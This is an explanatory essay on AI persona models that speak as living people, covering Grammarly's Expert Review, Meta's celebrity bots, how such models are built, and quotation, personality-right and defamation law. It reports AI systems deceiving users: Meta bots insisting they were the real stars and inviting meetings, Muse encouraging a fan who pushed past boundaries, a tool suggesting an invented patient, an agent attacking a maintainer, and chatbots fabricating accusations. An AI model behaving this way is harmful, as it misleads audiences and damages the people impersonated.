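# AI models that speak as real living people: attribution, fidelity, consent and disclosure

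## How AI models come to speak as living people

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the name or manner of a particular person. A persona model is one that someone has set up to do this through instructions, supplied documents or further training. The real living person it speaks as is its source. Some sources agree to this and help build the model, while others learn of it from the news. Persona models edit prose, discuss books and flirt with fans, and some are combined with other tools that give them cloned voices and moving faces. Several laws protect a person's voice and face against imitation but don't cover written imitation, which is one reason this section begins with a product that worked only in text.

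Grammarly, a writing assistant that claims 40 million daily users, launched a feature called Expert Review in August 2025, shortly before its parent company renamed itself Superhuman. The feature seems to have started using famous names some time after the launch, according to BusinessGhana's *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool*. Investigative journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what users saw. When they clicked a button, messages appeared saying that Grammarly was "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". A line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" then appeared with a short biography, followed by comments beside the draft, each under an expert's name and next to the relevant passage. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert, and another button inserted sample wording into the text. Bonifield,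 who tested the feature for The Verge, noted in *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* (2026) that the names had a checkmark icon beside them, much like a verified account's badge. Free accounts could run the review, but Kirchner found in *After criticism* that inserting the wording required a paid plan after a few demonstrations. That plan cost $12 a month.

The names included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, along with some dead writers. Angwin alleges that there were hundreds. The technology journalist Casey Newton tried the feature on 9 March 2026 and got advice under the names of Shoshana Zuboff and Timnit Gebru, two of the technology industry's best-known critics. His article *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* (2026) also reports that users could not pick a reviewer;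 the software chose one based on the draft. According to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whose name The Verge had found in the feature, pasted in one article after another but never got advice under her own name.

Much of the advice was bland. The comments under Angwin's name included "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake", which any editor might write. But another comment under her name suggested fabrication, which her profession forbids. The draft was a news article about hospital websites that passed private health information to Facebook, and the comment proposed replacing its factual first sentence with a scene about "Laura", a patient who books an appointment online while her medical details flow to the company. Laura did not exist, and Grammarly had written the full scene, ready to paste. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*,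 Angwin (2026) calls this deception, not editing. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes her as saying that such advice could end a journalist's career.

Superhuman defended the feature on several grounds. One was its wording, which described the suggestions as "inspired by" published work and disclaimed any affiliation with the experts or endorsement by them. Newton found that disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, and Bonifield found a subtle version in the side panel, but a reader looking at the comment itself saw the name. The company also argued that the experts' work was public and widely cited, but the "source" links that should have led to the work were often broken or opened unrelated articles. Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief of The Verge and another of the unwitting experts, challenged Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, in the podcast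 interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* (2026). Mehrotra maintained that the company was only attributing ideas to their authors. Patel answered, "You just made something up and put my name on it." Attribution means presenting words, views or a work as coming from a named or recognisable person, but Mehrotra used the word more narrowly to mean giving credit. Credit requires an existing work, and nobody has produced one for the headline advice under Patel's name.

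Mehrotra's stronger argument is that a user could have had the same experience by asking any chatbot to recommend suitable critics and imitate them. The names "came right from the popular LLMs", he told Patel in a passage quoted in *Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age. Newton partly agrees, because any chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" if told to, without permission, payment or even a fine-print disclaimer. The difference, for him, is that Superhuman turned this ability into a feature and sold it by subscription. Another difference is that someone who types Newton's name into a chatbot knows where the name came from, whereas a Grammarly user asked only for help with a draft and received advice under the names of Newton's colleagues.

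Wired reported on Expert Review on 4 March 2026, and two days later The Verge found its own staff in it. Superhuman responded by offering an email address to which experts could write to have their names removed. Wes Fenlon, a games journalist on the list, called this "laughably inadequate". It required people to object to a use that nobody had told them about. On 11 March the company disabled the feature, and Angwin sued the same day under laws on the commercial use of a person's name. In a statement to Times Higher Education, reported in *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026), Mehrotra apologised, said that the feature had been used very little, and called the legal claims meritless. He also promised a redesigned version. According to Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026), he said the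 original was meant partly to help experts "build deeper relationships with their fans".

### The range of current uses

Expert Review is one of several forms. In the simplest of the others, a user asks a general chatbot to answer as a particular person. Cole reported in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (November 2026) that Meta's chatbot Muse played real people in sexual conversations. Vanniall tested whether Muse would stop a fan who pushed past boundaries in a made-up scenario, and found that it encouraged the fan instead. Muse also generated images resembling real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026).

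With a celebrity bot, someone has prepared the character in advance and offers it to the public. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) describes dozens of these on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including versions of Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three. That employee's bots, some of which were invented characters, had drawn more than 10 million interactions. Over several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real stars and invited the tester to meet. Meta's spokesman said that such characters were acceptable if labelled as parody, but some had no label. Shortly before the story appeared, Meta deleted about a dozen bots, both labelled and unlabelled.

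The same technique produces an authorised persona when the source agrees. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, whose chatbot now discusses the book with readers and works his recorded words into the conversation. Other offers require less of the source. Fenlon recounts in PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) that, a week after Expert Review closed, the AI-detection company GPTZero offered him a single payment of $2,000 for an AI reviewer in his name. Fenlon was scornful, but the television producer Greg Altman had already signed up to lend his judgement to an AI critic of comedy sketches. Superhuman itself is building a store in which experts would offer agents of themselves and keep 70% of the revenue.

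Voice and video let AI models imitate how a person sounds and looks, which is how people ordinarily recognise one another. Jackson (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots had used the voices of celebrities such as John Cena and Kristen Bell in sexually explicit conversations with reporters posing as minors. In a 2026 lawsuit, a lifestyle creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY alleges that the company then used AI to make a video in which she appeared partially nude (Law360, *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*). Performers have begun to organise over such uses. On 30 November 2026, Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett were among the actors who urged the UK government to act against what Euronews called "malicious" deepfakes (*Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026).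 The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) also names Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman.

### How developers build a persona model

All of the text-producing systems above rest on one calculation. A language model takes a stretch of text, broken into words and pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

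P(next token | all the text so far)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. To make the answer sound like a given person, a developer can change the text to the right of the bar or the function P.

The simplest way is a prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, which may be as short as a request to answer as Stephen King. The name makes some continuations more probable, based on what the model learned in its original training from the person's published writing, interviews, and what other people have written about them. There is plenty of this material for a famous novelist, but for a little-known academic there may be only a few abstracts and a staff page, and the model then relies on what people in that line of work generally write. A prompt can also include material from the person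 being imitated. GPTZero planned to have the expert define some editing principles and then review sample outputs, with the result laid as a "template" over OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. Mehrotra's account of Expert Review, in which a general model proposed the experts and imitated them, suggests that it also used prompting, and the broken links are consistent with that account.

Retrieval adds a search of the person's writings or recordings, which the developer stores as a collection of passages. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning and adds them to the model's input. This does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The answer can draw on things the person has said, including things that were never on the public internet, and the developer can show the user which passages the software found. By Kaag's account,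 his chatbot brings the contracted commentary into the conversation verbatim. More often, the model writes new sentences around the passages, and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone which ideas came from the person.

In further training, often called fine-tuning, the developer shows the model many examples of the person's work and adjusts its parameters to make similar output more probable. Philosophers did this with the writings of Daniel Dennett. Fine-tuning can capture habits of phrasing and argument that an instruction would miss, but its output cannot be traced to a particular passage, because the examples survive only as changes to the parameters. Developers may combine all of these methods, and the choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. Platformer reports that the publisher Every collected 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee, built a copy-editing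 agent from them and tested it against her earlier work. Those edits record how Lee changed other people's sentences. Expert Review had no such record for its experts, whose published articles show only the finished text. Bonifield, whom the Verge editor Sean Hollister had once edited, saw the result. The imitation Hollister suggested adding an explanation that the draft already contained, while the real one prefers to cut such repetition. Mayur Joshi, an information-systems researcher quoted by Logothetis in *Online writing tool Grammarly facing lawsuit over AI expert review tool*, says that published work carries a person's expression, but a system that learns from it alone can miss the judgement that produced it.

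None of these methods stops the model from answering on subjects the person has never addressed. The probabilities over possible next tokens always add up to one, so the model always has something to write next. A search returns the nearest passages it has, even when they have little to do with the question, and training on old answers is useful to a developer because the model extends the pattern to new questions. The model can produce "I have never written about that", but is likely to only if the developer trains or instructs it to, or sets the search to return nothing when no passage is close enough. Expert Review evidently had no such check. When the author Benjamin Dreyer entered lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that printers use as filler, he received writing tips attributed to Stephen King. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* reports a milder case of the same fault, where the suggestions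 on a philosophy paper were sensible enough but basic and took no account of the paper's aim.

### Three questions, and whose interests they concern

An AI model that speaks as a real person raises three questions: how faithful the output must be to the source, what the provider must tell the audience, and what the source must have agreed to. Answering one does not settle the others. If Expert Review had produced exactly the comments that Angwin would have written, subscribers would have had better advice, but Grammarly would still have been using her name without asking or paying her. Altman's agreement with GPTZero does not show that he would make the criticism a user sees. A prominent label on a Taylor Swift bot would let fans know that they were talking to software, but it would not give Swift any more say in what the bot told them.

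The questions are separate because the people involved want different things. The source wants control over their name, their reputation and the income that the two can earn, and sometimes physical safety is also at stake. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA told Reuters that stars who already have stalkers face more danger when a chatbot claims to be them. The audience wants to avoid being misled and to get advice as good as they would expect from the person named. David Fewer, a Canadian technology lawyer also quoted by Logothetis, draws a legal distinction between these interests. He treats using a writer's persona without consent as a wrong to the writer, and whether a phrase like "inspired by" misleads customers as a matter of consumer protection, judged by the general impression that the product creates.

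The speaker is whoever uses the model to address an audience. This may be a company, a satirist or someone sharing a joke, and some speakers have good reasons to invoke a real person. When a reader of Language Log wondered whether even non-commercial imitations needed guardrails, the linguist Mark Liberman raised satire as a consideration on the other side. Another commenter argued that a business should be free to edit drafts by the rules in Strunk and White's style manual, and to tell customers so, without paying the authors' heirs. That seems right, but Expert Review went much further, since Angwin had published no rule that recommends inventing a patient. A person can also hold two roles or move between them. Kaag is both source and speaker when Rebind's chatbot uses his words. A Grammarly subscriber who pasted in the paragraph about Laura and published it would have gone from audience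 to speaker, answerable for the invention to readers who had never seen Angwin's name beside it.

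## Attribution and invented quotations

When Grammarly's software put "Lead with personal stake" beside Julia Angwin's name, a subscriber could think that Angwin had given that advice in print, that the software was guessing she would give it, or that she had let the product use her name and approved what appeared under it. These are different claims about Angwin, and different facts would disprove each one.

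People attribute words or views to someone in at least six ways. They quote the person, paraphrase them, predict what they would say, imitate their manner, imply that they endorse something, or speak for them with authority. A persona model can produce text of any of these kinds, and readers often have to guess which kind they are reading. Courts have dealt mostly with quotation, where the claim about the source is most exact.

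### One sentence, six claims

Suppose that Ruth Hale is a transport economist, and that the sentence at issue is "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre."

| Act | The sentence in this form | What the speaker claims about Hale | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Hale said, "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre." | She said or wrote these words. | She never said or wrote them. |
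| Paraphrasing | Hale has argued for a charge on driving into the centre. | She has said something with this meaning. | Nothing she has said has this meaning. |
| Predicting | If the council asked her, Hale would recommend a charge on driving into the centre. | She would give this answer. | She would give a different one. |
| Imitating manner | A column in Hale's clipped style ends with the sentence. | She writes like this. | She does not write like this. |
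| Implying endorsement | A campaign leaflet prints the sentence beside Hale's photograph. | She supports the campaign and agreed to appear. | She never agreed, whatever she thinks of the charge. |
| Speaking with authority | Hale's spokesman tells the council that her position is that the city should charge drivers. | She has empowered him to state her position and will answer for it. | She gave him no such power, or he went beyond it. |

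A record of Hale's speeches and articles can settle a dispute about a quotation or a paraphrase, since both concern what she has already said. Readers expect a paraphrase to use the writer's words and a quotation to use hers, but even her exact words can mislead. If Hale had said, "Some colleagues think the city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and they are wrong," a reporter could reverse her view by quoting only "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre."

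A prediction is about an answer the person has not given, so nobody can look it up. Asking them is only a rough test, because they may have changed their mind since or may answer differently on another day.

Imitating someone's style implies the least about what they think. A parodist can copy Hale's style perfectly while having her demand a motorway through the cathedral, and nobody who gets the joke will think she wants one. Imitation misleads when readers take the familiar style as evidence that the opinion is hers too.

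Endorsement and authority depend on what Hale has agreed to, not on what she thinks. She may favour the charge and still refuse to appear on anyone's leaflet. A spokesman can state a position she has never put into words, and it becomes hers because she gave him the job. Agreeing to a persona model does not by itself give the model that power. John Kaag let Rebind's chatbot use his recorded commentary to discuss *Walden*, but that alone does not make him responsible for every sentence the software composes around his words.

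One line of output can involve several of these acts. In Expert Review, the phrase "inspired by" suggested a paraphrase of published work, the comment was at best a prediction of what the expert would advise, and the checkmark icon hinted at endorsement. A company can then defend itself by saying it made only the weakest of these claims, even though its customers rely on the strongest.

Predicting what someone would say is different from quoting them, so an invented quotation is false even if the person later says the same words. Suppose that on Monday a news site asks a persona model of Hale about the city's plan, gets the sentence about charging drivers, and prints it in quotation marks as her response. On Thursday a reporter interviews Hale, and she gives the same answer word for word. The model predicted her answer correctly, but the quotation was false when the site printed it because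 she had not said it.

Even though the invented quotation matched the opinion Hale gave three days later, it was misleading because a quotation also reports that the person chose to speak. Hale may have been advising the council in confidence or waiting for the results of a trial, and Monday's readers would have wrongly believed that she had taken a public position. The site also had no way of knowing on Monday that the model's guess was good, yet it presented the guess as something she had said. If other outlets then repeated the quotation, a developer who later checked the model against Hale's published statements could be checking it against its own output.

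### Masson and the "material change in meaning" test

The leading American decision on altered quotations, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991), arose from a magazine profile. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was dismissed as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives in 1981, soon after he lectured on his theories about Freud. The journalist Janet Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a two-part article for The New Yorker, which Knopf later published as a book. Much of the article was long quotations in which Masson seemed to describe himself, and one reviewer concluded that his own words showed him to be a "grandiose egotist". Masson sued for libel. None of the six passages that reached the Supreme Court matched the tapes. Malcolm said she had not recorded some of the conversations and had typed up her notes of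 them, but Masson disputed this.

Because Masson was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the defendant published a statement knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was. Masson argued that a writer knowingly publishes a falsehood by putting words in quotation marks that the writer knows differ from what the speaker said, unless the changes only correct grammar or syntax.

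The court disagreed. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that deliberately altering someone's words does not amount to knowing falsity unless it results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". A reporter who works from notes has to reconstruct sentences, knowing that some of the words will not be the speaker's. Even a reporter with a tape has to add punctuation and cut rambling remarks. Kennedy saw no workable way to separate tidying from other changes except by comparing what a reasonable reader would take each version to mean. Libel law also exists to compensate people for damage to their reputations, and changing the wording does not cause that damage if the meaning stays the same. A plaintiff must therefore show that the writer knowingly changed his words and that the change gave readers a materially false idea of what he had said.

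The court then compared the passages with the tapes. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better". On tape he said that he "just liked it" and talked about returning to his family's roots. The court found no material difference. Another passage quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues regarded him as an "intellectual gigolo". On tape he said that they found him "a private asset but a public liability" and too junior to be seen with. A jury could find that the printed version accused him of trading his integrity for gain. Malcolm also quoted him as saying that he did not know why he had ended a paper with a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis. On tape he said that he had included it because he believed it. The court held that five of the six passages could go to a jury.

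It also rejected the court of appeals' broader defence, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson had said. Kennedy accepted that defence for writers who describe an ambiguous source in their own words, but not for those who use quotation marks, because readers take the marks to mean that they are reading the speaker's words and not the writer's interpretation. Under the lower court's rule, journalists could have quoted people as saying things they had not said, without fear of liability.

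Two other parts of the opinion matter for persona models. Kennedy explained that an invented quotation can injure someone even when nothing in it is untrue, because saying such a thing would show a bad trait or an attitude that the person does not hold. His example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made it up, Lennon's reputation could have suffered whether or not the comparison was accurate. Kennedy also recognised that readers do not always take quotation marks literally. In an earlier California case, a television reviewer had written a hypothetical conversation between two people at a station, which no reasonable reader would have taken for a transcript. A notice that a work is a docudrama, or that its author recreated conversations from memory, can have a similar effect. Malcolm's article contained no such clue, and it appeared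 in a magazine known for checking its facts.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, objected to the central test. White thought that, on the facts the court had to assume, Malcolm had asserted that Masson said certain words while knowing he had not, which was knowing falsehood by any definition. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." Writers who were unsure of the exact words could leave out the quotation marks. White has the better account of quotation, because quotation marks mean that the person said these words. In practice the two approaches differ less than his complaint suggests, because he agreed that a claim over a harmless misquotation should fail, though on the separate ground that the misquotation is not defamatory. He and the majority disagreed about the result for only one passage, the one about the middle name.

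The Supreme Court's ruling allowed Masson's case to go to trial, but he did not win. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required.

### The German right not to have words put in one's mouth

German courts protect a different interest, the general right of personality. They developed it from two articles of the constitution, which guarantee human dignity and the free development of one's personality. Damaging someone's reputation is one way to infringe this right, but there are others.

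The Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), usually known as Soraya, concerned an interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, that a freelance journalist had made up. An illustrated weekly ran it on the front page in April 1961, and the publisher had not checked it. The interview appeared to reveal intimate details of her life. In July the weekly printed a short statement from the princess that there had been no interview. She sued for violation of her personality right, and the lower courts awarded her 15,000 Deutschmarks.

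The publisher objected mainly to the damages. Germany's Civil Code allowed damages for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for them, and no statute did so for injuries to personality. The publisher argued that the civil courts had taken over the legislature's job and restricted the freedom of the press. The constitutional court upheld the award, reasoning that judges may give effect to constitutional values that the statutes express incompletely. The civil courts had already limited such awards to substantial injuries by sufficiently culpable defendants. Soraya did not have to show that the interview made people think worse of her, which matters because an invented conversation about someone's private life can be sympathetic throughout.

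Seven years later the court went further, in a case that involved no private details. Erhard Eppler, who led the Social Democrats in the state of Baden-Württemberg, was the complainant in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980). For the 1976 state election, the rival Christian Democrats sent their speakers a model speech that attributed to Eppler the idea of testing how much strain the economy could bear. Eppler denied saying this, in those words or in substance, and asked for an order to stop the party from repeating it. The constitutional court agreed with the lower court that the remark was not dishonourable and would not lower the public's opinion of him.

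The court nevertheless held that the right of personality can protect someone from this kind of attribution. People should generally be able to decide how they present themselves to others, including whether and how to share their own statements. A false attribution interferes with that decision if it impairs what the court called the person's "self-defined social image". The judges added that Eppler, not a court or the public, should define that image. The lower court would have violated the constitution if it had accepted that Eppler never made the remark but dismissed his claim because the remark seemed to fit him.

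Eppler still lost because the lower court could not establish whether he had made the remark, and the constitutional court allowed it to place the burden of proof on him. Because it is hard to prove that one never said something, the court relied on the other side's duty to specify when, how and to whom Eppler had said it, which gave him something to rebut. The Christian Democrats had supplied those details, but the evidence remained inconclusive. The decision establishes a right against invented statements that are not defamatory, but Eppler could not enforce it because he could not prove that the statement was invented.

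On the same day, the court decided a case about a critic who had misused real texts. After terrorists murdered the president of a Berlin court in November 1974, a television commentator accused intellectuals of having prepared the ground for violence. The only one he criticised by name for this was the novelist Heinrich Böll. He told viewers that Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused it of hunting terrorists without mercy. Böll sued for 100,000 Deutschmarks. An appeal court awarded him 40,000, but the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, reversed this. It found that Böll had never called the state a dungheap, but accepted the other quotations because an average reader could defensibly have understood his ambiguous writings that way.

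The Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The court reasoned that a quotation is a particularly sharp weapon because the audience takes it as fact rather than the critic's opinion, so the person quoted seems to testify against himself. Freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation. A critic may interpret an ambiguous statement as harshly as he likes, but he must make clear that he is interpreting. The court thought this would hardly burden commentators, since a few extra words would have been enough.

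Böll and Masson are similar despite their different legal settings. In both, a lower court had excused inaccurate quotations as reasonable interpretations, and the higher court replied that quotation marks, or their spoken equivalent, signal to the audience that the words are not an interpretation. The cases differ mainly in what else a plaintiff has to prove.

### A flattering invention under both laws

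Suppose a city magazine invents a quotation from Hale: "I changed my mind about the charge after listening to residents." Most readers would like her better for it, but Hale is furious because she has argued throughout her career that cities should base such charges on traffic data rather than on who turns up at meetings.

If Hale had never said anything of the kind, she could easily satisfy the *Masson* test in an American libel suit, because the magazine changed her meaning by inventing the quotation, but she would probably still lose. The California statute that applied in *Masson* covers falsehoods that expose a person to hatred, contempt or ridicule, cause others to shun them, or tend to injure them in their occupation. Hale could try to show occupational injury with evidence that other economists now doubted her rigour, but a remark that makes her look open-minded is a weak basis for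 that claim. She may have other claims, such as one under the right of publicity if the magazine used the quotation to sell something.

A quotation in which Hale appeared to praise herself would be different. One of the passages in *Masson* quoted the plaintiff as predicting that colleagues would call him the greatest analyst, after Freud, who ever lived. Although the content was flattering, a jury could have found that the boast exposed him to contempt.

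A German court following *Eppler* could not dismiss Hale's complaint on the ground that the quotation made her more popular. She could argue that the magazine had replaced her chosen image with one she rejects, and the judges would have to start from her own view of her image. The magazine would first have to say when and where she said the words, and she would then have to prove that she never did. She would be more likely to win an order against repeating the quotation than money, which German courts award only for serious infringements.

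The German approach gives the person quoted considerable power, which politicians have obvious reasons to abuse. The main safeguard is the protection in *Böll* for openly marked interpretation. Hale could stop the magazine from inventing her words, but not from writing that she seems, in its view, to have given in to the residents. This is a fair balance, because the critic loses only the ability to present invented words as hers. The German approach also suits persona models better than libel law does, since libel requires damage to reputation and most of what these models produce is too bland or agreeable to cause any.

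### AI-fabricated quotations in journalism

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article containing invented quotations. It was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used plotting software matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and the account had then published an attack on him. The article attributed to his blog the words "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, those words were not in the blog, and Shambaugh wrote that he had never spoken to the site. Ars Technica withdrew the article within two days. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) said that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called this a "serious failure of our standards".

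Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters on the article, took full responsibility. Harrison Dupré recounts in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool meant to extract verbatim quotes from source material. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and during that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words rather than the exact words. Edwards said that he and his colleague had written the article's text without AI. He no longer worked at Ars Technica by the end of the month.

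If Edwards's account is right, the software produced a paraphrase and a person published it as a quotation. Language models make this mistake easy because they can put quotation marks around an invented sentence as readily as a copied one, and a reader has to check the original to tell the difference. Edwards covered AI professionally and knew its weaknesses, so knowing about the problem is evidently not enough to prevent it. A single retraction doesn't show how often this happens, and this one came to light because the misquoted man read the article and objected.

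Shambaugh would have had little prospect of winning a libel case under *Masson*. The sentence attributed to him is sensible and does him no discredit, and if it fairly paraphrased his blog, the change in wording was not material. If a court treated him as a public figure, he would also have struggled to prove actual malice. Malcolm could have checked her text against the tapes she had, which the Supreme Court treated as evidence that she might have altered the words knowingly. Edwards could have checked the blog, but by his account he believed that he had the real words. A reporter who is deceived by a convincing false quotation from software can therefore be less culpable in law than one who invents it, even though readers receive the same falsehood.

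*Eppler* would have suited Shambaugh better, at least on proof, because the article named the blog as its source and anyone could see that the words weren't there. Ars Technica's rule is stricter than *Masson*. The site's editor, Ken Fisher, wrote that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said", which is close to White's position.

### Defamation suits over chatbot statements

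The first American lawsuits over chatbot output mostly concern false statements about people, not false statements in their voices. They are still relevant to persona models, because a court hearing a case about one would face similar questions about what readers believed, what the company knew, and how much weight to give a warning.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document, and it replied that it could not open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters, identified as its treasurer, of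 embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl, who had a copy of the complaint and sat on the foundation's board, confirmed within an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

In May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, so he also could not show actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. He had also admitted that the output did him no harm.

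OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be inaccurate supported the first two grounds, but the third did not depend on them. On the first, they helped to show that a reader like Riehl would have checked the output before believing it. Judge Tracie Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The judge had much other evidence on this ground too. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document he was asking about, the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data, and he knew from experience that the software sometimes made things up. On the second ground, the warnings were evidence that OpenAI had taken care, as was expert testimony, which Walters did not rebut, about the company's efforts to reduce errors.

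The case therefore does not show that a line such as "ChatGPT may be inaccurate" would protect a company by itself. A reader who knew nothing about the lawsuit and noticed only the small print might well have believed the accusation. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that suits of this kind would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to defeat liability, and he thinks the case was too weak to teach much. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, adds that courts may give warnings less weight as people rely more on AI at work and in daily life. Tedone suggests that an English court might also have rejected the claim, but on the ground that Walters's reputation suffered no serious harm, since the only reader did not believe what he read.

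Google has since made the argument from warnings about a much larger audience. In a January 2026 brief reported by Mealey's' *Google* (2026), it told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe that its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, convey facts, because disclaimers accompany them. The plaintiff appears to have been James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that the summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that one cited a Wikipedia article that did not mention a life sentence. In September 2026 the judge allowed part of his case to proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements were still appearing in late September.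 Google's position is awkward because the company offers the summaries as answers. It also requires the court to assume that ordinary users are sceptical without the unusual knowledge that Riehl had.

A second case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), has also survived an early challenge. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 about false statements from its chatbot Bard. His court complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and participation in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss the case. At that stage she had to accept his factual allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. For the purposes of its motion, Google did not dispute that AI output can be defamatory. It mentioned a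 disclaimer, but Starbuck's complaint did not discuss one, so the decision does not show how much legal protection a disclaimer gives. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also reports that he has dropped an earlier case against Meta.

Starbuck's repeated complaints could matter more than any warning to users. The *Walters* court held that a company is not negligent merely because it knows that its software makes mistakes. A company knows more than that if it has received letters about particular falsehoods and its software keeps producing similar ones. A German court has already held Google responsible in such a case. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* describes how Google's summaries linked two Munich publishers to dubious business practices, apparently after confusing them with other companies. The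 publishers had sent a formal demand to stop, according to ASIS International (2026), but the statements stayed up. The court ordered Google to remove them or pay a fine.

A persona model would make some of these arguments harder for the company. A chatbot speaking as Walters could, for example, have written, "I took money from the foundation." The Supreme Court pointed out in *Masson* that people readily believe a damaging statement when it seems to come from the person it damages. A user who had just set up the imitation would know that Walters hadn't said it, but someone who met one of Meta's celebrity bots, which often insisted that they were the real stars, might believe the star was speaking. If a user posted the sentence elsewhere without its source, it would reach new readers as an ordinary invented quotation.

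The wording of the warning would matter too. "May be inaccurate" warns readers that a statement could be wrong, but doesn't identify who made it. A notice that software, not Walters, wrote the words would work more like the docudrama notice in *Masson*, if people saw it. It would also largely meet the German requirement to mark an interpretation as one.

OpenAI could defend itself in *Walters* by citing its efforts to prevent errors. The developer of a persona model cannot call every invented sentence an error, because the product is meant to produce sentences the source never said. That may not help a plaintiff in an American libel case if the sentences are harmless, but it could be decisive under *Eppler*, which would require a company that presented such a sentence as the source's own to say when and where the source said it. The company's own records would show that a model wrote it.

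## Moral rights: integrity of the work and false authorship

If Ruth Hale, the transport economist, has also published essays, copyright law may give her claims even if nobody has quoted her. Most of copyright concerns money, and an author can sell the power to decide who may print or adapt her work. After the sale she keeps her moral rights, which are her personal rights in the work. The right of integrity lets her object to changes to the work that harm her honour or reputation. A separate right, against false attribution, lets people object when someone falsely names them as a work's author. A wholly new essay that a persona model writes in Hale's style usually does not infringe her right of integrity, but in Britain anyone who publishes it as hers probably infringes her right against false attribution.

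### Article 6bis of the Berne Convention

The main international source of moral rights is the Berne Convention, an 1886 copyright treaty. Article 6bis gives an author the right to claim authorship of her work. It also gives her a right of integrity, which lets her object when someone distorts, mutilates or otherwise changes the work, or takes some "other derogatory action in relation to" it, if this would harm her honour or reputation.

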